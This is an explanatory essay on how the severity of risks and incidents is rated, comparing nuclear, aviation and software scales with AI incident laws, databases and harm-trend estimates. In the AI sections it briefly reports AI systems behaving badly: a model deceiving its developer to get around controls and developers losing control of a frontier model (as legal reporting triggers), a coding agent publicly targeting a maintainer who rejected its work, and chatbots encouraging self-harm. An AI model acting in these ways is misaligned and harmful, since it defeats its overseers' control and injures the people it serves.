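To calculate that kind of mean, an analyst converts each probability into odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root of the product, where *n* is the number of estimates, and converts the result back into a probability. The table shows the different headlines that the same survey could support.

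| Calculation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Average answer when Bates asked for the overall probability | 23.2% |
| Product of the six average answers | 18.7% |
| Simple mean of each person's own product | 17.3% |
| Simple mean of the 5,000 simulations | 9.6% |
| Geometric mean of each person's own product | 2.3% |
| Geometric mean of the 5,000 simulations | 1.6% |

The geometric mean is so low because very small estimates pull it down. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, the simple mean is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.6%. Out of 1,000 worlds, half with each risk, about 100 would suffer the catastrophe. An insurer who used the geometric mean would set premiums for only 16 and collect too little to cover its losses.

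Critics of the essay made this objection, and it is correct if each simulation stands for a world we might live in, as Bates describes it. The overall risk is then 9.6%. A geometric mean is easier to defend for the different task of pooling several forecasters' opinions about the same event, and it has done well in tests on real forecasts.

Bates put more weight on the spread of the results than on the 1.6% figure. Just over half the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Bates concluded that funders should try to find out whether the real risk is low or high rather than plan for something in between, advice that does not depend on which average is right.

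The result depends on the spread being real, and the way a simulation mixes people's answers affects the spread. Suppose one person gives a probability of 50% for each of six steps and another gives 95%. Multiplying each person's answers gives 1.6% and 74%, with a mean of 37.5%. If the simulation instead picks each step's answer from either person at random, the mean falls to 14.5%. Mixing makes sense if the two people disagree about each step for unrelated reasons. If one of them is simply more worried about AI in general, mixing produces a view that neither holds. SaferAI's simulation avoids this by keeping each expert's estimates together until the end.

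The structure of the model can affect the estimate as much as the arithmetic. Because the model requires six things to all happen, a low probability at any step makes the result low, however likely the other steps are. But the model covers only one AGI. If developers built ten, each with an independent 1.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 15%.

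### Objections and the modellers' answers

Critics usually object that all these figures look far more precise than the knowledge behind them. Murray and colleagues partly agree, and advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that experts can see which estimates they disagree about and correct them. A rating such as "High" also depends on judgements about attackers and damage, but a critic may not be able to tell what those judgements were.

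Published estimates can still come from unreliable experts. If experts are well calibrated, about 95% of true values fall below their stated 95th percentiles. Few AI experts have had a chance to check their own calibration, because so few of the events they estimate have happened. Murray and colleagues found that their experts varied greatly in how confident they were about judging their own uncertainty.

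Slight overconfidence in experts' estimates can greatly change a model's results. In the hypothetical attack, suppose the stated 95th percentiles for all three factors were really 90th percentiles. The median loss would still be $10 million, but the mean would rise from $226 million to about $1.7 billion and the 95th percentile from $610 million to about $1.9 billion. Training experts on questions with known answers could reduce this error, although good calibration on those questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on unprecedented events.

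Better-calibrated experts would not solve the problem of missing scenarios. A model of known cyber attacks leaves out new kinds of attack that only AI makes possible. It can also miss that a very profitable attack attracts more criminals, and that heavy losses lead companies to improve their defences. SaferAI's modellers regard the fact that their models are static as a major weakness. They also have not yet compared their results with real incidents.

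One critic suggested that experts should estimate the total damage directly so that they can take such reactions into account. The modellers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that asking only for a total makes it hard to tell whether two experts disagree about the facts or are imagining different attacks. The critic answered that experts can agree on the narrow questions but disagree about how to combine them. Nobody has tested the two approaches against each other on AI-enabled cyber attacks. In Bates's survey, the two approaches gave similar averages, 23.2% and 18.7%, which shows that people were fairly consistent but not that either figure was right. Asking for both kinds of estimate would at least reveal large differences that need explaining.

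The modellers' best answer is that a model can compare safeguards reliably even when its estimate of the total loss is unreliable. In the hypothetical attack, a safeguard that halves the number of systems harmed in each organisation halves the median, mean and 95th percentile loss, whatever the cost per system. A company could therefore choose between that safeguard and one that cuts the number of systems harmed by a third without knowing whether the mean loss is $226 million or $1.7 billion. It would still need a reliable estimate of the total loss to decide whether either safeguard is worth $50 million.

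## Should an incident be rated by the harm it did or the harm it could have done?

SaferAI's modellers estimate losses before they happen. After an incident, an analyst can study a real event but must still decide whether to rate the harm it did or the harm it could have done. Suppose an airliner with weakened brakes stops a few metres before the end of a runway, with two burst tyres and no injuries. The actual severity is the damage to the tyres, while the potential severity is the harm the landing could credibly have caused, which might include deaths.

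Actual harm is easier to check than potential harm. Two people who count damaged tyres or deaths should get the same number, and they can compare it with last year's. But the number depends partly on luck. Suppose an airline has 20 landings a year with a brake fault, and one in 100 such landings ends in a crash that kills 40 people. The average is eight deaths a year, but there is an 82% chance that a given year has none, so a manager who looked only at actual harm would usually conclude that the brakes were safe.

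Rating incidents by potential severity lets analysts learn from near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which reviews incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and less than 1% did major harm. However, nobody can observe potential harm, so two raters may judge the same airliner incident differently, one picturing the plane rolling onto grass and the other a fire that kills everyone on board.

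Choosing which harm to rate is similar to choosing between a bound and a best estimate. Recorded harm is a lower bound on what the same fault could do. The accident most likely to have followed is a best estimate, specifically the mode, and the worst credible accident is an upper bound. Nuclear officials mostly rate actual harm, aviation analysts rate a likely accident, and software security analysts rate something close to the worst credible outcome.

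### The nuclear scale

A group of experts first met in 1989 to design the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES). According to NRC staff, levels 1 to 3 are "incidents", levels 4 to 7 are "accidents", and events without safety significance are level 0. The European Nuclear Society describes each level as about ten times more severe than the one below.

Officials look at an event in three ways, as *The International Nuclear Event Scale* explains:

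- **People and the environment:** the radiation doses people received and the material that escaped.
- **Radiological barriers and control:** high radiation levels or spilled material that stayed inside a major facility.
- **Defence in depth:** safety measures that did not work as intended, even if nothing escaped.

The final rating is the highest of the results. Defence in depth can contribute at most level 3, so a near miss can be rated as an incident but never as an accident. A reactor that avoided a meltdown only because one valve worked would be four levels below the top of the scale. This keeps speculation out of the upper levels, but readers cannot tell from the rating how bad the meltdown would have been.

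A single level can also cover very different events. The IAEA leaflet *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* lists a 1987 accident with a radiation source in Goiânia, Brazil, which killed four people, at level 5. The Three Mile Island accident caused no immediate deaths but is also at level 5, mainly because the reactor core was severely damaged. Energy Encyclopedia's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* describes the scale as a way to communicate with the public, not to compare the safety of plants or countries.

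### The aviation scales

Many airlines use event risk classification, a method from an industry working group called Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS). The analyst judges what the most credible outcome would have been if the event had escalated into an accident, and how effective the remaining barriers against that accident were. A matrix combines the two judgments into a value from 1 for a harmless event to 2,500 for the most serious.

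The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, notes in its review of the method, *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), that the most credible outcome is "subtly different" from the worst one. Grimsey, an aviation safety consultant, explains that the difference matters because if analysts used the worst credible outcome, every event would end up in the top row of the matrix, and they could no longer use severity to decide which events to investigate first.

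European authorities have used a more detailed scheme since January 2021, which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) sets out. Assessors must rate the risk of an event and not its actual outcome. They work through four steps:

1. Choose the most likely type of accident from a list of ten, such as a collision in the air or an aircraft leaving the runway.
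2. Choose a range of possible deaths, based on the size of the aircraft and whether it was near a populated or high-risk area. The type of accident and the range together give a severity letter, such as M for 2 to 19 deaths, S for 20 to 100 and X for more than 100.
3. Identify which of eight barriers stopped the event from becoming an accident. Add its weight to the weights of any later barriers that would still have worked, and convert the total to a score from 0 (no barriers left) to 9.
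4. Combine the letter and the score, and look up the result in a table of high, elevated and low risks.

The rules settle some questions that an assessor would otherwise have to answer by imagining what could have happened. For example, an assessor cannot rate an aircraft leaving the runway higher than S, however many people it carries.

Suppose the airliner with weak brakes has 80 seats, so its letter is S. A warning light came on during the landing, and the captain then braked as hard as possible and used full reverse thrust. The assessor must decide whether the warning or the last-second recovery prevented the accident. Under the table's assumptions, the later barriers would have worked too.

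| What stopped the accident | Weights counted | Rating | Numerical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late recovery by the captain | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | S2, high risk | 5,000 |
| The warning and the crew's response | 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6 | S3, elevated risk | 500 |

Both answers are reasonable, but one is ten times the other. So people can follow careful rules about severity and still disagree widely about how close the accident came to happening.

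Assessors can add up the numerical values to follow a trend. An actual accident with 20 to 100 possible deaths has a value of 500,000, so 100 landings rated S2 count as much as one such accident. In effect, this gives each landing a 1% chance of ending in such an accident. The Commission does not explain in the regulation where these factors of ten come from, and a different factor could reverse the ranking of two airports.

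ICAO considers event risk classification simple and useful, but it lists several limits. Analysts can use the method only for events that have already happened, and they need a model of their own organisation's barriers. The working group no longer meets, and nobody has reviewed the method since 2010. ICAO also notes that the method's designers did not intend it for other industries, so anyone rating AI incidents this way would have to work out what the barriers are.

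### The software vulnerability scale

Security analysts use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. They rate the flaw rather than an event, so a flaw can score 10 before anyone has exploited it.

In FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the base score, which the software's vendor usually provides, assumes the "reasonable worst-case impact" across the places where people use the software. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* warns that "reasonable" does not mean the absolute worst case. An earlier FIRST guide tells analysts to count only what an attacker gains from the flaw. For example, if the attacker already had permission to read a file, reading it adds nothing to the score.

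Two other groups of inputs describe current threats and the user's own environment. In version 4.0, these inputs default to the values that give the highest severity (FIRST, 2023). A company can then lower the score if, for example, it keeps the affected computer off the internet. FIRST says the value of making these adjustments is "often overlooked". A company that skips them is treating an upper bound for all users as an estimate for its own computers.

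Missing information also raises the score. If a vendor announces a flaw but gives no details, analysts at the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) score it 10.0. This protects users when a vendor hides how serious a flaw is, but a 10.0 can then mean either that the flaw is known to be extremely dangerous or that its severity is unknown. A separate label for unknown cases would avoid the confusion.

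### One landing, three ratings

The next table applies the principle behind each scale to the same landing. The airliner cannot have a real INES level or CVSS score, because INES is for radiation and CVSS is for software.

| Principle | What the analyst considers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: actual harm, with failed barriers rated separately | Two burst tyres, no injuries, a failed maintenance check | An incident, below the level of an accident |
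| Aviation: a likely accident and the remaining barriers | The aircraft leaves the runway, with 20 to 100 possible deaths and little left to prevent it | High risk (S2) |
| Software: the reasonable worst case for the fault | The same brakes on a full aircraft, landing on the shortest wet runway it regularly uses | As many as 80 deaths |

The software principle gives the most alarming result partly because the analyst is rating the maintenance fault rather than this landing. The result would be the same if a mechanic had found the fault in the hangar. An airline can use it to decide whether to check the rest of its fleet, but it does not measure how close these passengers came to dying.

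An incident record can include all three results if it has a separate field for each. The potential severity should come with a written scenario and a list of the barriers that remained. Another analyst can then see whether a disagreement is about the likely accident, the number of people it could have harmed or the strength of the barriers. A combined score would hide the reason for the disagreement, and adding actual deaths to hypothetical ones would give a meaningless total.

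### What Fukushima's provisional rating could claim

Even actual harm can take weeks to measure. INES lets officials issue a provisional rating before they have all the facts, then a final rating with an explanation of any differences. After the Fukushima accident began on 11 March 2011, Japanese authorities raised their provisional rating in steps, reaching level 5 on 18 March and level 7 on 12 April. If each level is ten times as severe as the one below, the increase from 5 to 7 multiplied the stated severity by about 100.

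Much of the radioactive material had already escaped by 18 March, so at least part of that increase came from better estimates rather than a worsening accident. Level 5 was reasonable only as a lower bound. Anyone who read it as a best estimate would have thought the accident was comparable to Three Mile Island.

A provisional rating can justifiably set a minimum level for an event, based on the evidence available by a given date. It should also list what nobody has measured yet, give the highest level that the evidence cannot rule out, and state when officials will review the rating. On 18 March that might have meant "at least 5, possibly 7". The rating should not imply that the accident is over or that the final rating will be close to the provisional one. People deciding whether to evacuate a town need the upper figure because they have to act before the measurements arrive.

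Even a final rating of level 7, the highest level, gives only a lower bound on an accident's severity, because that level has no upper limit. Planète Énergies' *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* gives both Chernobyl and Fukushima as examples of level 7, although Chernobyl released several times as much radioactive material.

Early INES ratings tend to be too low because officials wait for evidence of harm, while early CVSS scores tend to be too high because analysts assume the worst until they learn more. Either approach can work if readers know whether the first rating is likely to rise or fall. In a database that mixed the two, the events with the least information would look mild or severe depending on who had rated them.

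### Do raters agree?

A rater who judges what could have happened usually knows what did happen, and this knowledge can distort the judgement. Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with their outcomes. The students had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, but they still rated the decision-maker's thinking as better when the outcome was good, even though those who were asked said outcomes should not count. Psychologists call this tendency outcome bias.

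Dillon and Tinsley (2008) found a similar effect with near misses. In one experiment, people judged space mission managers who had all made the same decisions. They judged a manager whose mission escaped failure by luck much as they judged one whose mission succeeded, and more favourably than one whose mission failed. In another experiment, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk than those who did not. They seem to have taken the lucky escapes as evidence that the danger was small.

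These experiments tested judgements about decisions and risks, not severity ratings, but the same bias could easily affect a rater. Someone who knows that the airliner stopped in time may credit the crew's skill when the main reason was an unusually long runway. Potential severity would then be rated closer to actual severity, which defeats the purpose of recording it separately. Removing the ending from the report before a rater assesses the barriers might help prevent this.

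Raters appear to agree less than the scales' precise numbers suggest. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they rated some features of common flaws inconsistently, even though CVSS has a detailed manual. In a follow-up with 59 of the users, 68% gave the same flaws a different severity rating than they had before.

ICAO expects aviation experts to judge remaining barriers much less subjectively than they judge likelihood in an ordinary risk matrix. That is plausible, because a barrier either worked or didn't, but ICAO gives no measurements of agreement between experts to support it. Ratings that focus on actual events can also be inconsistent. Wikipedia's *International Nuclear Event Scale* notes that events at the boundary between INES levels 0 and 1, where there is little or no harm to measure, are difficult to rate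 consistently.

Raters who agree, like the experts in the MIT survey, can still all be wrong, and a new scoring rule can change their ratings even when the danger stays the same. Dark Reading's *CVSS 4.0 Offers Significantly More Patching Context* describes a Cisco study that compared scores for 3,862 flaws under versions 2 and 3 of CVSS. The average score rose from 6.5 to 7.4, and 1,077 of the flaws moved from low or medium severity to high or critical. An analyst who compared scores from before and after the switch could wrongly conclude that software had become more dangerous.

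### How severity thresholds affect what people report

An incident can be rated only if someone reports it. In the industries that Wei and Heim reviewed, the law generally requires reports only of severe actual harm, such as a death or serious injury. If the hospital study were typical, a rule limited to major harm would collect fewer than ten of every 1,000 incidents. Extending the rule to any harm would collect fewer than 200 and still leave out the other 800 or so, which would be near misses. But a very low threshold can overwhelm investigators with reports of little use.

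Regulators often rely on voluntary systems for reporting near misses. The best-known is US aviation's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it, and because NASA does not regulate airlines, pilots have less reason to fear punishment. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement. When the US railway regulator set up a similar system, only 23 of about 800 companies took part. The number of near misses in a voluntary database therefore depends heavily on how much potential reporters trust the system.

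A threshold based on potential severity would bring more near misses into a compulsory system, but it would let companies argue about what could have happened. Companies have evaded even rules with simpler definitions. Wei and Heim describe car manufacturers who told US investigators that defects were not safety-related. One of them later recalled cars for the problems the investigators had identified. Some states also exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the attacker also took the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

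Regulators could reduce such arguments by listing observable triggers. An aviation rule might require a report whenever an aircraft stops within 100 metres of the end of a runway, whether or not the airline thinks a crash was likely. Analysts could judge the potential severity after the report arrives. For severe incidents, Wei and Heim suggest a short report soon after discovery, which the company can amend as it investigates. A provisional severity rating could be amended in the same way, provided that the regulator keeps the earlier versions so that people can check later whether first ratings tend to be too high or too low.

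## How do AI incident rules and databases assign severity?

Legislators set thresholds that determine whether a company must report an AI incident. Database editors rate severity after the incident, mostly from news reports. AI incidents have no common severity scale like INES for nuclear events or CVSS for software flaws.

Many of the definitions in use come from the OECD. It counts an event as an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

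- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an AI hazard. It also has more severe categories, the serious hazard and the serious incident, and calls the worst events disasters. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. The same mistake is a hazard if a pharmacist notices it, an incident if the patient takes the dose and falls ill, and a serious incident if the patient dies.

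In 2025 the OECD used the same definition of an incident in a common reporting framework, which it intends as a benchmark for every country and industry. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found that regulators and database editors still define, classify and report incidents inconsistently.

### What must companies report?

The table compares the EU AI Act with California's SB 53, signed in September 2025. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

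| Law | What triggers a report | Basis | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A death | Harm done | 10 days |
| EU | Serious harm to health, property or the environment | Harm done | 15 days |
| EU | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Harm done | 2 days |
| EU | A breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | A breach, not always with further harm | 15 days |
| California | Someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights, causing death or bodily injury | Control failure and harm done | 15 days |
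| California | A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Control failure and harm done | 15 days |
| California | Harm from a catastrophic risk | Harm done | 15 days |
| California | A model deceives its developer to get around controls, which materially increases catastrophic risk | Control failure and harm threatened | 15 days |

California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts California's four triggers. An earlier version of the act set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

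Both state laws apply to only a handful of frontier developers, while the EU's rules cover more companies. Those responsible for high-risk systems report to national authorities, and developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office, guided by the Code of Practice. According to Mengesha and colleagues, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026, and none of these laws requires anyone to publish the reports.

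Most of the triggers depend on harm that has already happened. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody got hurt, California's first trigger would not apply, although the thieves could misuse the model for years. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, identify the deception trigger as the only one that works without confirmed harm. Even that one excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. (They also describe the weights trigger as covering property damage, which does not appear in the wording that Sidhu and colleagues give.)

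Gomez and colleagues want reports before harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the dangerous event and its results. For example, a developer may see a model help someone with a biological weapon but never learn what that person did next. The World Health Organization already takes this approach to smallpox, requiring countries to report every case. This rule resembles a conservative bound on potential severity because officials treat every case as serious without first estimating how far it might spread.

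California's numerical thresholds are clear but high. The state defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If one fault caused three separate incidents that each did $900 million of damage, the total would be $2.7 billion but no incident would reach the threshold.

EU rules for financial companies avoid this by requiring them to combine computer incidents that share a root cause. The rules' thresholds are also much lower, and include 100,000 affected clients, 10% of users and a cost of €100,000. A breach affecting 10,000 people would meet the 10% test at a company with fewer than 100,000 users. The EU AI Act's criterion of "serious harm to a person's health" could cover many more incidents than California's law but, unlike that law, has no measurable level at which harm becomes serious.

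### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues designed their own criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. An assessor applies them in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude this field, as they may for military uses?
3. Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once.
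4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was this a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

They tried the criteria on ten incidents, asking at which step each would have triggered a response and on what evidence. They then varied the details to see when the answers would change. "Alert" means that countries should share information or offer support.

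| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualized images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
| A network linked to Russian military intelligence planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |
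| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

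The three incidents were discarded for reasons other than low severity. Military targeting was outside the scope, and in the school shooting AI was a possible means of detection, not a cause. In the ricin case, nobody had confirmed that the plotters used AI. Discarding that case treats an unknown cause as ruled out, whereas the analysts who give undescribed software flaws a 10.0 assume the worst. A third option is to keep the case open until investigators know more.

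The Grok and chatbot cases show how incidents can add up. Grok users made about 6,700 such images an hour at the peak. One image might be level 2 or 3, but Gomez and colleagues rated the whole set level 4 or 5, so it met the fifth criterion. But they also report that, by the scale's numerical descriptions, neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Both were at level 3 in several categories, and the criteria have no rule for combining categories. On a strict reading, then, two of the five incidents listed as escalated would not have met the criteria.

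In the Moltbook case, the harm done was much less severe than the reasonable worst case. In less than three minutes, the researchers reached about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which let software log in to a service. The harm done was level 2 or 3, but it could have been level 4 or 5 if criminals had exploited the database first. The number of tokens limits how many tokens criminals could have stolen, but not how much damage they could have done with each one. An "alert" is a reasonable response, but readers cannot tell from the word alone that the two severity ratings were so far apart.

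The study cannot show how often the laws miss serious incidents. The same researchers chose the incidents, wrote the criteria and judged the results, and they acknowledge that other assessors might judge differently. They also did not apply the laws to each incident. Their more useful finding is that a threshold needs definitions and data that often do not exist yet.

### Harm with no beginning or end

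An incident report normally describes a single event, but some harm is continuous. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Nobody can say when this incident began. An alert for severe incidents would stay on permanently if these cases counted as one incident, and would never be triggered if each conversation counted separately.

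Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring such harm the way banks monitor fraud, with an alarm when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. For example, a regulator might act if the share of affected users rose from 0.07% to 0.10%. But if the tolerance were based only on past rates, half a million affected people would count as normal, so the regulator would also need an absolute limit, perhaps on the number of people seriously harmed.

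Companies would first have to measure the same thing. Anthropic found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. This rate cannot be added to OpenAI's estimate because Anthropic counted conversations, OpenAI counted users, and they looked for different problems.

### How does the MIT AI Incident Tracker rate harm?

The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly news articles, that volunteers submit. An older severity scale on its site gave the same label to harm that happened and harm that nearly happened, so "Severe" could mean that a few people had died or nearly died.

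The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates the same incidents in more detail. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed its data from June 2026, which covered 1,498 incidents and ten kinds of harm:

- physical harm, and damage to infrastructure, property or the environment
- financial loss
- malicious content, unequal treatment, and harm to civil rights, democracy or privacy.

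Each incident has 30 ratings, three for each of ten kinds of harm. Giudici and colleagues describe direct severity as harm the incident itself caused, indirect severity as secondary harm, and inferred severity as further harm the rater deduces from the information. If a chatbot leaked medical records, the direct harm would be the loss of privacy. Indirect harm might include money patients later lost to fraudsters, and inferred harm might include losses that the report did not mention but that probably followed. Because inferred severity concerns what probably happened rather than what could have happened, it is not a reasonable worst case.

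The ratings run from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*. The June data also contain zeros, which Giudici and colleagues treat as no recorded harm. A rating of 1 may also mean no harm. On a similar scale in an MIT FutureTech survey of experts, level 1 for financial loss covers $0 to $10,000. In the June data, 1,166 incidents (78%) had a direct financial rating of 1 and ten had a 5.

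*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) uses a language model to produce severity ratings in two steps. The model first summarizes the reports and lists the harms. It then rates each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original articles had led to mistakes. It also writes a short justification for each decision so that people can check its reasoning.

Spot checks suggested that the model's severity rating was one or two points away from a human's for about 20% of incidents, and much further away for a few. Errors were more common for harms that are hard to count, such as damage to civil rights. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* notes that nobody has completed a systematic validation study. Another of the initiative's pages reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. However, the supporting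 article has not yet appeared, and the comparison is reassuring only if the experts agree closely.

Even a low error rate can make a list of the worst incidents unreliable. Suppose ten of 1,000 incidents should be rated 4, and the model mistakenly gives a 4 to 1% of the rest. That would add about ten false cases to the list, so about half of it would be wrong even if the model found all ten true ones.

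The ratings are also easy to misuse in calculations because the steps between them may not be equal, as with the MIT survey's scores. Mylius does not claim that a 3 for privacy is equivalent to a 3 for physical harm. Giudici and colleagues avoid treating the ratings as quantities by measuring how concentrated the incidents are at particular severity levels. Environmental harm had the highest index, 0.461, and they suggest that categories with a high index may deserve closer attention.

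That ranking could mislead someone setting priorities. If every incident had the same rating for all three types of severity, the index would be at its maximum of 0.462, whether that rating was negligible or catastrophic. Environmental harm is close to the maximum because nearly all its ratings are negligible. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* reports only one incident with a direct environmental rating above 1. Giudici and colleagues do warn that a high index does not mean greater severity.

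### How much harm do incident records miss?

An incident enters a public database only if somebody notices the harm, connects it to AI, records it and discloses it, and the database picks up the report and accepts it as relevant. If half the incidents that reached each of these six stages passed it, one in 64 would enter the database. If 60% passed each stage, the database would hold about three times as many incidents, even though the amount of harm had not changed.

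The incidents that get recorded are not typical. Mengesha and colleagues expect good coverage of sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking people who can attract attention, such as a fatal crash, but poor coverage of slow or scattered harm, such as a credit-scoring model that unfairly penalizes people in certain postcodes. Companies also miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

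Databases can also count the same incident more than once. The OECD's monitor groups news articles within a four-day window, so a later article about an old incident can become a new entry. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for self-harm linked to chatbots, they found 77 matches for 2025. Without duplicates and general articles about the problem, three cases remained. They argue that so much harm goes unreported that even an inflated count is probably a lower bound. That is reasonable for most kinds of harm, but analysts should still remove duplicates before comparing years.

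Self-driving cars are a rare case where media-based records can be checked against compulsory ones, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen et al., 2026) compared the AI Incident Database with California's reports. The database had at most four incidents a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, or 0.20 after allowing for late news coverage. The database therefore did not capture a steady fraction of collisions, so multiplying its counts by a fixed factor would not have recovered the real trend.

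### Self-harm conversations per use

An analyst can separate growing danger from growing use by dividing the harm by a measure of exposure, such as conversations or miles driven.

Mengesha and colleagues did this for US conversations in which someone seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They took OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. They applied it to the estimated number of all weekly US chatbot users, which grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

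| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% |
| Harm count from the AI Incident Database | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |

The recorded count for 2024 is a valid lower bound, but the best estimate is more than a million times higher. The recorded counts also rise far more steeply than the estimated harm, which grew by about two-thirds while the estimated share of harmful replies fell by almost half.

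The researchers assumed that 60% of replies were harmful through July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, after OpenAI had updated its model. If the number of users grew steadily, harmful replies fell from roughly 640,000 in July to 130,000 in December. On these assumptions, total harm was higher in 2025 than in 2024 but was falling quickly by the end of the year.

These estimates depend heavily on one company's figures. OpenAI measured harmful replies in "challenging" conversations, so 60% may be too high for ordinary ones. The researchers also assumed that every other chatbot performed as well as ChatGPT, which could be too optimistic for companion chatbots designed to agree with their users. The figure of 4 million does not measure injuries, and it weights a reply that encouraged suicide the same as one that only failed to discourage it.

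After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues put a 59% probability on "mitigating", their term for rising use with less harm per use. They put 10% on "escalating", in which harm per use rises, and 32% on a trend too small or unclear to classify. They treated errors in their estimates of use and harm as independent, although they had calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share with harmful replies. An error in the number of users would change both estimates by the same proportion and leave the share unchanged, so "mitigating" may be more likely than 59% if OpenAI's test results are right.

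Deliberate attacks are harder to measure because attackers do not report their failures. The same researchers tried to count AI-enabled data breaches at large financial companies. In the records they used, breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300 in a year, while those at companies known to be large fell from 117 to 50. No source showed which breaches involved AI. The researchers classified the trend as unknown rather than choosing one of the two series.

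### Crashes per mile, and how bad they are

The data on automated vehicles are better. US regulators received 537 crash reports that fitted the researchers' definition in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The vehicles drove an estimated 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so reports per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5.

The mileage for 2025 is uncertain because Mengesha and colleagues had to extrapolate it from the miles driven by one company, Waymo. They averaged two estimates of Waymo's share of all automated miles, 49% and 68%. Using either estimate alone would give a rate of about 4.4 or 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so this uncertainty does not change the direction of the trend.

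These rates count a dented bumper the same as a fatal collision. Most of the reports involved property damage, not injury, so the overall rate could fall while injuries became more common. Suppose a fleet has 950 damage-only crashes and 50 injury crashes in 100 million miles, then 1,050 damage-only crashes and 150 injury crashes in 200 million miles the next year. Its overall crash rate falls from 10 to 6 per million miles, while its injury crash rate rises from 0.5 to 0.75. An analyst can allow for this by giving worse crashes more weight.

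| Measure, per million miles | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes, counted equally | 10 | 6 |
| An injury crash counts as 10 damage-only crashes | 14.5 | 12.8 |
| An injury crash counts as 20 damage-only crashes | 19.5 | 20.3 |

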